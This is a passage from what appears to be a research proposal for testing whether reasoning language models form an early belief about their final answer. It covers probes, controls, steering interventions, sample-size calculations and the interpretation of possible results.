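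The models must also make enough mistakes to show what the probes predict when a model is wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha's preregistered test on the outputs of computer programs needed at least 40 errors per model, but the models made only 7 to 12.

Reasoning models also need a token limit high enough to let them finish. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Han and colleagues got a final answer from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 670 of 1,000 MMLU-Redux questions and only 15 of 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. Dropping unfinished chains probably removes many of the hardest questions.

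### A task with a known correct belief

In another task, evidence arrives step by step and a program calculates the ideal belief. Suppose a robot is in one of four rooms. A good sensor indicates the right room 91% of the time and each wrong room 3%. Each of two weak sensors indicates the right room 40% of the time and each wrong room 20%.

| Evidence | Kitchen | Hall | Each other room |
|---|---|---|---|
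| None | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Good sensor reports the kitchen | 91% | 3% | 3% |
| Weak sensor reports the hall | 88% | 6% | 3% |
| Other weak sensor reports the hall | 83% | 11% | 3% |
| Correction: the good sensor was broken | 14% | 57% | 14% |

Before the correction, the hall is already the room named last and most often, so a probe that responds to how recently or often a room is named would already favour it. A probe that reads a correct belief should favour the kitchen until the correction, which names no room, and then switch to the hall.

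The model would reason after each report, and the researchers would train probes to predict the ideal probabilities. The probes must not be able to read the answer from a single phrase in the text. When Ravulapalli and Chadha tested models on objects that move between boxes, probes recovered the boxes' original contents 54 to 87% of the time but their current contents at most 29%.

### Measurements and controls

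At the end of every sentence, the researchers would apply single-token and attention probes for the final answer, and force the model to answer. They would also use the same kinds of probe to predict the next candidate, and compare the results for the two targets just before each name. They should fit new probes for each model, choose the layer on separate data, and repeat the training with several random seeds, because one of Han and colleagues' secondary results changed category with three seeds instead of one.

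Resampling takes much more compute. Ten continuations from each of 100 sentences per question, on 3,200 questions, would come to 3.2 million for one model at one level. A random sample of 200 questions would be enough to show how predictable the outcomes are.

The probes need four controls:

- *Random weights:* a randomly initialised copy of the model that reads the same chains.
- *Shuffled labels:* answers shuffled among chains at the same position.
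- *Text only:* a classifier that sees the words but no activations, and a rule that repeats the last candidate named. In Han and colleagues' test of Qwen3-8B, a similar rule beat the baseline by 17.5 points, compared with 63 for the probe.
- *Planted signal:* a weak answer signal added to the activations.

The experiment should also test whether the probe finds information that is missing from the model's output probabilities. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one classifier on activations and another on the model's scores for each candidate. On the errors of a fully pretrained Pythia-1.4B, the classifier trained on activations had no clear advantage.

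Each model should also read the chains written by the other versions of the same size. If the difference between a chat model and a reasoning model disappears when they read the same chains, the difference in the chains they wrote probably caused it. The researchers could also leave the reasoning section empty, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) did with Olmo 3, to see what the trained weights do without a written chain.

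### An intervention that can fail its own test

To find out whether a model uses the belief, the researchers would replace the part of each activation that the probe reads. If v is a probe direction of length 1, h the current activation, and g an activation from a chain that favours another candidate, the new activation is

h′ = h + (v · g − v · h) v

They would make this change to every token up to a chosen sentence, then let the model continue without intervention. If the model uses the belief, its later reasoning and its answer should move towards the other candidate more often than after changes along random directions.

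The researchers must first show that making the same change just before the answer switches most answers, say 80%. Han and colleagues' steering failed a check of this kind. The researchers should also decide in advance how small an effect counts as none, for example less than 5 points.

An intervention can work even when the probe gives it the wrong target. At an early stage of Pythia-1.4B's training, Ravulapalli and Chadha corrected 239 of 298 errors by steering towards the right answer, but only 56 by steering towards the probe's answer. Steering towards the probe's answer also lowered accuracy over all questions from 25.5% to 23.8%, because it made some right answers wrong. The experiment should therefore test both targets and report the effect on all questions, including those the model first got right.

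### How many questions

If a probe's accuracy is p on n independent questions, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of p. For 500 two-option questions with accuracy at chance, that is 4.4 percentage points.

The researchers should average the readings within each question before computing a confidence interval, because readings from different tokens or sentences in the same chain are not independent. The final answer is the same throughout a chain, so most of its readings repeat the same success or failure. If each of the 500 chains has 100 sentences, counting all 50,000 readings separately would wrongly shrink the interval to 0.44 points.

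To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₀ to p₁, the experiment needs about

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

questions. Nine models at two levels make 18 tests, and some would probably succeed by luck at the usual 5% threshold. Dividing the threshold by 18 raises the 1.96 to 2.99.

| Rise above chance | Two options, one test | Four options, one test | Four options, 18 tests |
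|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 780 | 610 | 1,130 |
| 3 points | 2,180 | 1,670 | 3,110 |

Comparing models with each other takes more questions than comparing a model with chance. To test whether reasoning training matters more in large models than in small ones, the researchers have to compare two differences, and the result combines the statistical errors of four groups. Detecting a 5-point gap between the two differences takes up to about 3,140 questions per group.

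A reasonable choice is 3,200 test questions per model and level, with separate questions for training the probes. If 10% of the answers are wrong, there will be 320 errors to study. A probe score of exactly 25% on all 3,200 questions would rule out a true accuracy above about 27.3%, after correcting for 18 tests.

### What each result would mean

| Result | No running belief | Early belief | Undecided measurement |
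|---|---|---|---|
| All models show early answers on immediate questions, but only late answers on worked ones | Holds for worked questions | Holds for immediate questions | Earlier conflicts came largely from tasks and probes |
| Only reasoning models show early answers, even when all models read the same text | Holds for models without reasoning training | Holds for reasoning models | Unlikely to explain the difference |
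| On worked questions, a leaning appears well before the text settles the answer, changes with the reasoning, and affects the outcome | Contradicted | Incomplete, since the belief also develops during reasoning | Contradicted |
| Probes find no answer, but do find the planted signal and the beliefs about rooms | Supported | Contradicted for beliefs these probes can read | Less likely |
| Probes find neither the answer nor the planted signal | Unresolved | Unresolved | Supported |
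| Probes do no better than the text-only classifier, or mainly follow the next name | Unresolved | Unsupported | Supported |
| Probes find an early answer, but a valid intervention does not change the outcome | Contradicted as to presence, but not use | The answer is present, but the model may not use it | Resolved for presence only |

The first result seems the most likely, given the evidence so far. The third would be the best evidence of tracking.

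### Studies that come close

Han and colleagues' study is the closest to this design. They fixed their main rules before fitting the probes but recorded them privately, so they call the study pre-specified rather than preregistered. They say it still lacks, among other things, a complete comparison of models and tasks, more wrong answers, and an intervention that passes its own check.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tested preregistered predictions on successive Olmo 3 checkpoints from reinforcement learning. It studied the word "wait" rather than beliefs, but it shows that researchers can commit to predictions about training stages before they see the results.

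### What would remain open

Even a clear result would leave some doubt about larger models. The main comparison only covers models up to 14B, and comparing the 70B pair cannot separate the effects of reasoning training from those of the chat training that came before it. The parcel and sensor problems are also much simpler than the ones people give to reasoning models, and a model might hold beliefs in a form that none of the probes can read.

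Closed models are the hardest to test, because outsiders cannot run the probes or the intervention, and many companies show only a summary of the reasoning. If a company lets users write the beginning of a model's reasoning, outsiders can still force answers and resample. The companies could run the full experiment themselves under rules published in advance, and release the results without the weights.
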